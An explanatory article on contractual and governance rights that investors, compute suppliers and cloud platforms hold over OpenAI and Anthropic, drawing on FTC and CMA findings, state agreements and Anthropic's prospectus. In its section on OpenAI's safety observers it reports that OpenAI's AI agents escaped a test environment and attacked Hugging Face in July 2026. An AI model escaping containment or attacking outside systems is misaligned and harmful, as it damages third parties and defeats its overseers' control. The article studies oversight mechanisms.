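# Contractual levers for AI safety in investor, compute and platform partnerships

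## What do investors, compute suppliers and platforms agree with an AI developer?

A contractual lever for AI safety is a right, in a contract between an AI developer and a business partner, that the partner could use to make the developer more careful. For example, the partner might insist that outsiders test a model before its release, or that the developer share what it knows about the model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed contracts with their partners to get money, computers and customers, and the partners signed to earn a return. Whether these contracts can also be used to improve safety depends on their terms.

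Most of these agreements remain unpublished. Outsiders know their contents from company announcements, press reports, regulators' inquiries and, since 26 October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company had to file before selling shares to the public.

### Three kinds of partner

Investors supply the capital a developer needs to build a model before it can sell it, and the cost of building one has risen steeply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that the figure would move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission, the competition and consumer-protection agency, quotes him in its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half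 of 2026 but still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*.

A compute supplier rents out the specialised chips used to train and run models, along with the buildings, power and networks that support them. Few companies can do this at the scale a leading developer needs. FTC staff found that chips were so scarce in late 2023 that developers reported waiting months for them on the major clouds. Changing supplier is also slow. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips and offer them only through their own cloud services, so a developer that has built its software around those chips must rewrite part of it to leave.

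The third kind of partner, the platform, resells the developer's models to customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer a catalogue of models in their cloud services. A business with an Amazon account can add Claude to it, and Amazon bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The Hindustan Times reported that such sales through the three clouds grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first six months of 2026. The fee was roughly 16 cents per dollar of these sales in 2025, according to a Reuters estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

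Often one company is investor, compute supplier and platform at once. Amazon and Google are all three for Anthropic, as Microsoft has been for OpenAI, and all three companies also build their own AI models. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models over Claude. The overlap also matters for safety, because a developer has an ordinary business reason to refuse when a partner that is also a rival asks for its test results.

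### The vocabulary of the contracts

Investors in AI developers usually get a minority stake, an ownership share too small to decide shareholder votes alone. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, citing TechCrunch, put Amazon's stake in Anthropic after its listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, based on the October filing, had reported that Amazon's stake was capped at 12%, and neither outlet explains the difference. A minority stake may also consist of non-voting shares, which give the holder a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale but no vote on general shareholder matters. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the class of Anthropic stock held largely by strategic partners is non-voting.

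Some of the money arrives as a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Suppose a lender puts in $1 billion and may swap the loan for shares at a price that values the company at $20 billion. If the company is later worth $200 billion, the swap yields about a twentieth of the company, worth some $10 billion, ignoring shares issued to others in the meantime. Until it makes the swap, the lender is a creditor and has no shareholder's vote. Accounting rules treat the growing value of such notes as a loss to the borrower. That is why $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 came from the changing value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

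Investors can also hold back part of an investment, called a tranche, until a stated condition is met. NDTV Profit reported that Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in tranches of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching specified milestones in computing capacity. Those milestones reward growth, but the parties to such a deal could agree on a different condition.

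A second group of terms covers what the partner may learn and what it may block. A board observer may attend board meetings and receive the board's papers but cannot vote. An information right entitles the partner to documents or reports specified in the contract, such as quarterly accounts. A consent right, also called a protective provision, lets its holder block actions listed in the contract, such as the sale of the whole company. It covers only those actions, so an investor with a consent right over a sale cannot use it to block the release of a model unless the contract lists that too.

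A right of first refusal lets its holder match a third party's offer before the developer accepts it. If a rival cloud provider offered the developer a block of chips, the holder could take the business on the same terms. The right is weaker than a consent right because the developer can go ahead with the rival if the holder declines. The holder must see an offer to match it, so the right also gives it some information about the developer's plans.

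Exclusive supply goes further, because the developer promises to buy compute from only one partner or to sell through only one partner. For example, OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019.

The largest sums are in take-or-pay terms, which require the buyer to pay for contracted capacity even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon through April 2036 and must make up any shortfall with a final payment. It can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's commitments to Google, at least $114.5 billion through 2033, and to Microsoft, $44.9 billion, are also due regardless of use. A developer that delays a model because of a bad safety test result loses revenue and still owes for the capacity, so take-or-pay terms make such delays more expensive.

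### What the FTC staff found

The FTC staff report of January 2025 is the best source for comparing several contracts at once. In January 2024 the Commission sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions about their business for a study without bringing a law-enforcement case against them. The orders required the five companies to hand over their agreements, including side letters, along with documents showing how far each partner influenced the other and internal papers on exclusivity and competition. The companies supplied material until September 2024.

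The orders covered three partnerships. According to public figures, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. An FTC staff blog post published with the report put the total at more than $20 billion. To protect trade secrets, staff aggregated or anonymised the companies' information and redacted many passages. Findings therefore typically begin with "at least one partnership", so readers learn that a right existed but not who held it.

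The staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Partners had used these consultation rights to differing degrees. The public examples of control both involve Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

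The findings on exclusivity include a parity clause, a type that outsiders seldom discuss. At least one developer effectively could not launch a new model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it, or keep a substantially better model for its own customers. The purpose was commercial, and one cloud company described parity in launch dates as its "core ask". But such a clause can also affect how a developer releases a model, because the developer might need its partner's agreement to try the model on a small group of its own customers and watch for trouble before widening access.

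All three partnerships committed the developer to spend a large part of the investment on its investor's cloud services, which staff called circular spending. This limited the cloud companies' risk, and one company noted in an internal document that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its developer ran out of money. A supplier that can do this depends less on its customer than the size of the contract suggests, at least while chips are scarce.

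The staff's findings about information sharing are the most relevant to safety. At least one cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and customer counts from its developer's direct business, and in at least one case the contract explicitly required the developer to share financial and performance data. Documents also described access to the specifications of the newest models, development methods, and the processes for testing and deploying those models. Some partners exchanged engineers, who worked inside the other company's teams, and one respondent called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

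So by 2024 at least some partners already had the kind of deep technical access to frontier developers that outside safety testers would want. They had obtained it to build products and plan data centres. The key terms that the FTC staff list include no duty to let anyone evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities or to disclose safety results. Some contracts may still have contained such a duty. The FTC was studying competition, and none of the five sets of questions in its orders covered safety, so the staff would have had no particular reason to mention a safety clause in the agreements that the companies handed over.

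The FTC announced a 5–0 vote to let staff publish the report, but two commissioners dissented from part of it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the fifth section, in which staff discuss how the partnerships might affect competition. He argued that a quick study of three deals could not support such speculation, and that readers should skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns and described the evidence as "snapshots". Each joined the other's statement. Their objection does not extend to the fourth section's account of the contract terms, which both thought worth publishing.

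Holyoak also warned that contracts between cloud companies and developers might come to include design requirements for AI products, which she worried would restrict speech. A clause requiring safety tests would use the same mechanism, so anyone who proposes one should expect the same question about who gave two private companies the job of deciding how AI products are designed.

The report describes terms as of September 2024, with public information up to January 2025, and some arrangements have since changed. Anthropic's September 2023 contract with Amazon committed Anthropic to spend $4 billion over five years, and its present commitment is more than 25 times that. Microsoft, which the staff studied only as OpenAI's partner, now supplies Anthropic as well. The report is therefore good evidence of the kinds of rights partners ask for, but it doesn't reliably show who holds which rights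 today.

### When a right becomes a lever

From here on, "lever" means a contractual right that lets one party make a course of conduct more or less attractive to the other. Many of the rights above do not meet this definition. A right works as a safety lever only if it has a trigger (an event that brings it into play), a way for the holder to observe that the event has happened, a remedy the other party wants to avoid, and a holder willing to use it. For example, FTC staff found a right to advance notice in one partnership, but unless the contract also gives the partner a way to act on that notice, the developer can proceed over the partner's objections.

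A hypothetical clause shows how much can go wrong. An investor has promised a developer $2 billion in two equal installments and has paid the first. Under the contract, the investor may withhold the second installment if the developer releases a model that no independent tester has examined for dangerous capabilities.

The trigger is less clear than it looks. "Releases" leaves out a model that the developer's own staff use internally for months, and a tester who spent an afternoon typing questions into a chat window has arguably "examined" the model. The investor can see a public launch, but not whether a test took place or what access the tester had. To check, it also needs an information right, perhaps to a dated report straight from the tester; otherwise it has to rely on the developer's word.

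Whether withholding a tranche hurts the developer depends on its finances and share price at the time. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so losing $1 billion would have reduced that by less than 1%. The same loss would have been serious in 2023, when Anthropic was raising money from Google in amounts of up to $2 billion. If the contract fixed one share price for both tranches and the company has since doubled in value, withholding the second tranche helps the developer, because it no longer has to sell shares at half their value.

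Under the clause, the investor "may" withhold the money, so it can choose whether to act. If it also rents chips to the developer and sells the developer's models, a delayed launch costs it fees, and a public dispute over safety lowers the value of its shares. It also has reasons to act, since an accident with a model sold on its own platform could bring lawsuits and angry customers. But unless the danger looked both large and close, the investor would probably waive the breach, perhaps in exchange for something it wanted more, such as a lower price for the next block of shares.

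## What can the holder of a minority stake or an observer seat do?

The investor in that example negotiated one right for one specific event. Most investors hold more general rights, which they negotiated to protect their money. From weakest to strongest, these rights let an investor receive information, send an observer to board meetings, vote, block certain decisions, choose a director and sue.

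Corporate law limits what a minority shareholder or board observer can do. Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group. Section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law puts a company's board in charge of managing it, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Owning a tenth of a developer therefore doesn't by itself give an investor a say in whether it releases a model. The investor has to persuade the directors, replace them or hold a written right that binds the company.

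Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and OpenAI, describes a charter that changes this balance for safety and security issues. On those issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. An investor who wants a dangerous model delayed can therefore appeal to this duty, and other investors can't argue for an earlier release on financial grounds.

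### Information and observer seats

An investor entitled only to quarterly accounts won't learn of a failed safety test until it has cost the company money. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and must now publish its accounts, so a right to accounts alone adds little. A right to test results or incident reports would be far more useful, but the investor has to ask for it specifically.

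Some investors may not want unpublished safety information, because US law restricts trading on important information that the public lacks. A fund that learned of a serious unpublished test failure might have to hold its shares until the company disclosed the problem.

An observer learns more than someone who only reads reports, because the observer hears what the directors ask and how the managers answer. The observer can also speak if the board allows it, and a well-informed question may change a decision. But the observer has no vote, and a confidentiality clause may stop them from disclosing a worrying result outside the company.

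The agreement that creates the observer seat also determines what the company can withhold from the observer. A careful company would want to exclude the observer when its lawyers advise the board, since an outsider's presence can put the confidentiality of legal advice at risk. It would also want to exclude the observer from discussions of contracts with the observer's employer, or of products that compete with that employer's.

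Such exclusions could keep a cloud company that also builds AI models out of many of the discussions that matter for safety. A board discussing whether an unreleased model is too dangerous to launch is also discussing a future product, so it could ask a rival's observer to leave. A partner that wanted the seat for safety purposes would have to negotiate an exception for those discussions, perhaps by agreeing to send an independent expert who is barred from passing product details back.

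### OpenAI's two safety observers

OpenAI Group has two observers whose job is oversight, both from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and obtained commitments before agreeing not to object.

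Several of these concern the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but may attend every meeting of its board and the board's committees. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get on safety and security, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The memorandum with California calls these "full observation rights" and lists no circumstances in which the board may ask him to leave.

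Paul Christiano is the second observer. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its own board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and announced that he would observe OpenAI Group's board without a vote. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later tested frontier models for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he remains an adviser. The Foundation said that in his government role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so his work with OpenAI leaves the government with less of his expertise.

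The Foundation gave Christiano the seat without requiring him to buy shares. The two states had required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* added that this director would become a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. The states wanted such directors because nearly everyone else on the Foundation's board also sits on OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation is supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

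Christiano's access is less clearly defined than Kolter's. The Foundation's announcement does not specify which meetings he can attend or which papers he receives, and the detailed rights in the memorandum belong to the committee's chair. Christiano may have the same access in practice, but the published documents don't guarantee it.

Even Kolter's rights cover only information that someone has shared with the board. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition that opposed the restructuring, described the events in its September review of OpenAI. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that the evaluation need not stop. OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.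 The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. An observer who attends every board meeting will still miss an incident if the staff handling it don't consider it serious enough to report to the board.

Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation access to its research, models and employees where the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. This access would let the committee look for problems itself, but using it takes people, and the committee consists of part-time board members. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to help oversee the company.

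In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) did not present his seat as a reason for confidence. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices, and he asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

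### What a vote is worth at Anthropic

A shareholder's vote is more formal than an observer's advice, but its value depends on who holds the other votes. Anthropic has five classes of share, according to Financial Express's account of the amended prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Vote on general shareholder matters | Claim on profits and sale proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the total | Yes |
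| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total, from a single share | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Ordinarily none, but its single share elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, apart from certain legal exceptions | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

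The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote in general shareholder votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can decide the outcome, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change that outcome "regardless of how they vote."

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, so their stakes currently carry none of the general votes. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives those stakes as 14.7% and 13.7%, based on an amended filing of 17 November.

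If every Class N share became a Class A share, all the shares with a claim on profits would together carry 49.9% of the votes. Amazon, with 14.7% of those shares, would have about 7.3% of the votes, and Google would have about 6.8%. Together they would own more than a quarter of the company and cast about 14% of the votes, while the founders would cast 50.1%.

The founders' personal holdings can be used to check this method. Dario Amodei has 3.2% of the Class A shares after the offering. Financial Express reported that this gives him 1.6% of the total vote, which is 3.2% of 49.9%. His power comes mostly from his seat in Founder LLC.

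Converting all its remaining notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.8%, although Amazon has chosen not to waive a contractual cap on its ownership. Even if it held 23.8% and its shares carried votes, Amazon would have less than 12% of the general vote.

The filing used the middle of an expected price range of $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, at $83, so the final percentages differ slightly. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.1 trillion before counting stock options and similar claims, which implies roughly 13.25 billion shares. Amazon holds 1.92 billion and Google 1.79 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), which works out at about 14.5% and 13.5%. The same page also gives lower, "fully diluted" stakes of close to 11% and nearly 10%, which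 include shares that would be created if employees and others used their options and similar rights.

Non-voting Class N shares become voting Class A shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated third party, as Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) explained. The buyer gets the votes, so Amazon can't gain any by converting its own shares during a dispute.

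A buyer of Amazon's whole holding would get more than 7% of the vote, because Google's shares and the rest of Class N would still have no vote. Based on figures in the 17 November filing, Anthropic has about 7.4 billion Class A shares. Adding Amazon's 1.92 billion would give the buyer about a fifth of the enlarged class and 10% of the general vote. The threat of such a sale might worry Anthropic's managers, since selling so many shares at once could lower the price, but a lower price would hurt Amazon too.

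Similar calculations can't be done for Anthropic's other partners from the ownership disclosures. Nvidia, for example, bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing, but Asianet Newsable noted that Anthropic does not individually name holders with less than 5% unless they are selling in the offering.

Voting for a proposal can be useful even when it is sure to fail. If most of Anthropic's independent shareholders supported a proposal asking the company to publish more test results, the founders could defeat it, but they would have to do so in public. Customers and regulators might draw conclusions from the result. Amazon and Google can't take part in such a vote because their shares carry no ordinary voting rights.

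The founders' control will also end once most of them have left, because the Class F share will then disappear and other shareholders' votes will count for more. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving for three years. Normally only about a third of the seats would be up for election in any year, so a new majority of shareholders would need more than one election to replace most of the board.

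### Blocking a decision

The strength of a consent right doesn't depend on how many shares its holder owns. For example, OpenAI's memorandum with California lists the actions for which OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval. They include changing the company's public purpose, selling the company or its main assets, and creating new shares that can vote for directors.

The Foundation holds these rights through a class of OpenAI stock called Class N, which is also the name of Amazon's stock in Anthropic that carries no ordinary vote. The terms of the Foundation's stock give it control of OpenAI Group, even though its economic stake is only 26%, less than twice Amazon's share of Anthropic.

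The list resembles one an ordinary investor might negotiate, as it protects the company's structure and the holder's place in the company. It does not cover model releases. OpenAI dealt with those separately, by promising a contract between OpenAI Group and the Foundation giving the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

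This comes close to a complete safety lever. The committee can learn of a planned release through its chair's access to the board, and it has a remedy the company would want to avoid. It also appears willing to act. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, found this encouraging but noted that outsiders don't know when the delays happened or why.

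Kolter also said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed the model's release. A company would find it hard to ignore such a request from someone who can block a release, but an investor with only an information right could wait weeks for a reply while the launch went ahead.

The trigger is the weak part, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as relating to "safety and security". A public launch of a new model surely does. Restarting an internal test after an agent has misbehaved should too, but the company might treat it as an engineering matter and never ask. That distinction would have mattered in July, when the harm came from models that OpenAI was still evaluating.

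A business partner would find this arrangement harder to enforce. Managers who ignored the committee would risk a confrontation with the Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group. A cloud company with the same clause and a non-voting stake could rely only on the contract. No public document shows that Amazon or Google has a right to block Anthropic from releasing a model.

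### Choosing directors

A director can vote on the board, see its papers and attend its meetings by right. But a director owes duties to the company, so an investor may pick someone who shares its concerns about safety but can't tell that person how to vote. Similarly, the memorandum with California requires people who sit on both OpenAI boards to take annual training on the principle that they owe their duties to the mission and not to private interests.

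A company's insiders sometimes include people who work for its investors. Anthropic's prospectus covers the holdings of insiders including Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic shares. This does not show that Spark has a contractual right to choose a director, or that it has ever used its position to press for safety measures.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023 to protect its mission, appoints and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three seats. Anthropic intends the Trust to have five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and none may have a financial interest in the company. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble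 of sorts on the character of those individuals."

The Trust may not work as a safety control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, read the prospectus closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks it looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body." That second point is a judgement about the Trust's people and priorities, so it could change with new trustees.

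Even a majority of directors may not decide what happens to a particular model. Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the prospectus who at Anthropic has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Under OpenAI's own framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the Safety and Security Committee can step in.

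For someone who controls the board, replacing the chief executive may be the only sure way to stop a release. OpenAI's board tried to replace its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though an independent review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

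The investors got much of what they wanted, although the decision belonged to the board. A partner's influence can therefore exceed its formal rights, especially when employees want the same thing. But these investors wanted the chief executive in place to protect the value of the business. A partner that wanted to delay a profitable model could expect much less support from employees, because many of them own shares and would lose money.

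### Going to court

The usefulness of every right above depends on whether its holder can enforce it. If a developer withholds a report that it promised to an investor, the investor can sue for breach of contract. Damages would be of little use, because it is hard to put a price on not having read a safety report, and the investor's shares may even have risen after the launch. The investor needs a court to order the developer to hand over the report before the model is released.

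A claim that the directors failed in their duties would be harder to win. A shareholder in Anthropic might argue that the board released a model without properly considering the people it could harm. The directors could answer that they had weighed those people's interests against shareholder returns and the company's public purpose, as the law requires. Unless the records showed that they had ignored a clear warning, a judge would have little reason to prefer the shareholder's judgment to theirs. A shareholder in OpenAI Group would have a simpler argument, because its directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. Evidence that they released a model early to please investors would show a breach of the charter.

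The attorneys general of Delaware and California are better placed than investors to enforce OpenAI's commitments. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's memorandum is a signed agreement, and either side can take a dispute over it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The Foundation must give the state at least 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control of OpenAI Group or a change to its mission. California can hire experts to examine those changes and charge the Foundation reasonable costs.

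The memorandum applies only to California and OpenAI, and it gives investors no rights of their own. Its 21-day notice also covers changes to the company's structure, not model releases. If OpenAI released a model over the committee's objection, the state might learn of it from the news, and would then have to persuade a court to act after customers had begun using the model.

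## Why do large partners give up votes and board seats?

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by the time of the October prospectus, yet it has no votes, no director and no observer on Anthropic's board, according to NDTV Profit. An investor of that size would normally expect at least one of these. Competition law is part of the explanation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build AI models, so each is funding a rival when it invests in OpenAI or Anthropic. To demand safety information or stop a release, they would need the kinds of rights that competition authorities look for when assessing whether one company has gained influence over another.

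These partners also lose little money by going without votes. Amazon's total claim on Anthropic, including notes it has not yet converted into shares, was worth $386 billion in December, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* (2026). That value doesn't depend on votes, and the founders could outvote Amazon anyway.

### What counts as influence in UK merger law

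The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined three of these partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and published its reasoning with the confidential parts removed. The CMA can review a deal as a merger if it brings two businesses under common control, and for this purpose a company can have control without a majority of the votes.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes three levels of control. A company has material influence if it can affect another company's policy, which includes the other company's strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, whatever its formal rights. The highest level is a controlling interest, or outright legal control. Moving up a level can count as a new merger, so a partner that already has influence may face a review when it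 gains more.

Officials look at the whole relationship, including votes, board seats, supply contracts, loans, and whether others follow a shareholder's advice because of its expertise. They give a right to veto proposed policies as an example of influence that falls short of control. A right to stop a model's release fits this example because deciding what to launch and when is central to a developer's commercial policy.

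The CMA also examines loans that give the lender more rights than it needs to protect its money, which matters for partners that hold convertible notes. An investor could argue that a safety right protects its money, because a serious accident could make its notes worthless. None of the three published decisions addresses that argument.

A partner with influence over a developer risks a long investigation more than an automatic ban. The CMA has jurisdiction only if the developer's UK turnover exceeds a threshold (£70 million at the time of the 2024 decisions) or if the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. It must then assess whether the deal is likely to reduce competition substantially. The Microsoft inquiry took 15 months, and the law firm Macfarlanes remarked that the CMA's initial announcement did not make clear why a dispute mainly about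 jurisdiction had taken so long.

### Three partnerships, three reasons

The CMA closed all three cases at this first stage. It ruled on Amazon in *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and on Google in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), and it ruled on Microsoft last.

| Partnership | Main rights examined | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Notes convertible into non-voting shares; rights to advise managers; non-exclusive supply and resale | No merger to review; influence left undecided | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
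| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | Non-voting shares and notes; rights to advise managers; non-exclusive supply and resale | No material influence | Google had no votes, board rights or power of consent, and Anthropic had other investors and suppliers |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Investor vetoes; a former observer seat; computing supply; a licence to OpenAI's technology | Material influence since 2019, but not control | OpenAI could still act against Microsoft's interests and had reduced its reliance on Microsoft |

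Amazon and Google could each consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon also had a right to hear first about any potential change of control, with time to make a counteroffer. The CMA wrote that Amazon's rights to consult and advise could, in principle, contribute to material influence. It did not pursue the question because Anthropic was too small in the UK for the CMA to have jurisdiction.

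Less than two months later they had to decide the same question about Google. They concluded that the right to consult alone was unlikely to give Google material influence, since other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. Google's expertise carried little extra weight because Amazon and other shareholders had expertise too. Google and Anthropic staff were often in contact, but mostly about technical matters such as making the computing and sales agreements work. Those agreements did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent before acting.

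So Google passed the CMA's review partly because it lacked the kind of right that would make a strong safety lever. If its contracts had let it veto releases, the CMA could not have given that last reason. The CMA also didn't learn of Google's consultation rights until April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon, although the side letter that contains them dates from October 2022.

Anthropic had its own reasons to want this result. Its spokesperson welcomed the finding and stressed the company's independence, the East Anglian Daily Times reported. A developer that sells through three competing clouds would find it awkward if one of them could steer its decisions, so it may refuse a partner's request for a veto even where competition law would allow one.

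Amazon's case could be decided differently today. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, told the CMA that Amazon and Anthropic could hardly supply 25% of any relevant market. It pointed out that the CMA itself had counted over 300 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as Claude. The CMA found no basis for the 25% test either.

Anthropic's UK sales have very probably passed the old turnover threshold of £70 million (about $88 million). The company's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, with almost two-thirds of it from the US, according to Business Standard, and it took in more than three times its 2025 total in the first half of 2026. If Amazon now asked for a board seat or a veto, it couldn't rely on Anthropic being too small for the CMA to review the deal.

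### Microsoft's observer seat

Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI in 2019 and 2021 let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft never did, and the 2023 agreements omitted that right. When the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, Microsoft was told less than an hour before the public announcement, even though it was OpenAI's largest investor.

Microsoft had other ways of applying pressure. Two days later it announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him, and Microsoft made the threat credible by publicly confirming that it would hire any who wanted to come. By the evening of 21 November, OpenAI's managers had announced Altman's return. The CMA concluded that he might not have returned without Microsoft's support. But his own efforts and the staff's petition mattered too, and officials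 called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events."

In December 2023 Microsoft obtained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to OpenAI's nonprofit board. An observer would have been more likely to learn of a decision like Altman's dismissal before the press did. The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December because it suspected, from Microsoft's role in the crisis, that the company's influence might have grown into control. Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024.

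The CMA does not explain why. The timing suggests that scrutiny played a part, and the surrender helped Microsoft's case, since officials listed it first among the signs that Microsoft's influence had limits. But Microsoft had already given up its right to appoint a director in January 2023, almost a year before the inquiry. It may have been thinking of regulators even then, because it sent the CMA a briefing note about the new agreement on 1 February. It had also never used the right, and may have seen little value in it.

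The observer seat probably didn't decide the case. Officials gave particular weight to changes in the computing contract, announced six weeks before the decision, which made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. They also pointed out that OpenAI had raised money from other investors and that the nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten.

Even without the observer seat, Microsoft had what officials called a high degree of material influence, which came from its money, its computers, its rights over OpenAI's technology and its regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers. A partner can evidently give up its observer seat and keep most of its commercial influence. But it loses the board papers and the chance to hear directors argue about a risk, which are the parts of the relationship most useful for safety.

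Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, although OpenAI at first denied this. The admission did Microsoft little harm, because too much time had passed for the CMA to review influence that began in 2019. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained control.

Microsoft therefore has more freedom than Google to ask for a safety right. A new right at OpenAI would matter to the CMA if it helped turn Microsoft's existing influence into control, whereas a strong new right at Anthropic could give Google material influence for the first time. But OpenAI's restructuring in late 2025 changed Microsoft's position as a shareholder, so the CMA might want to review that relationship again.

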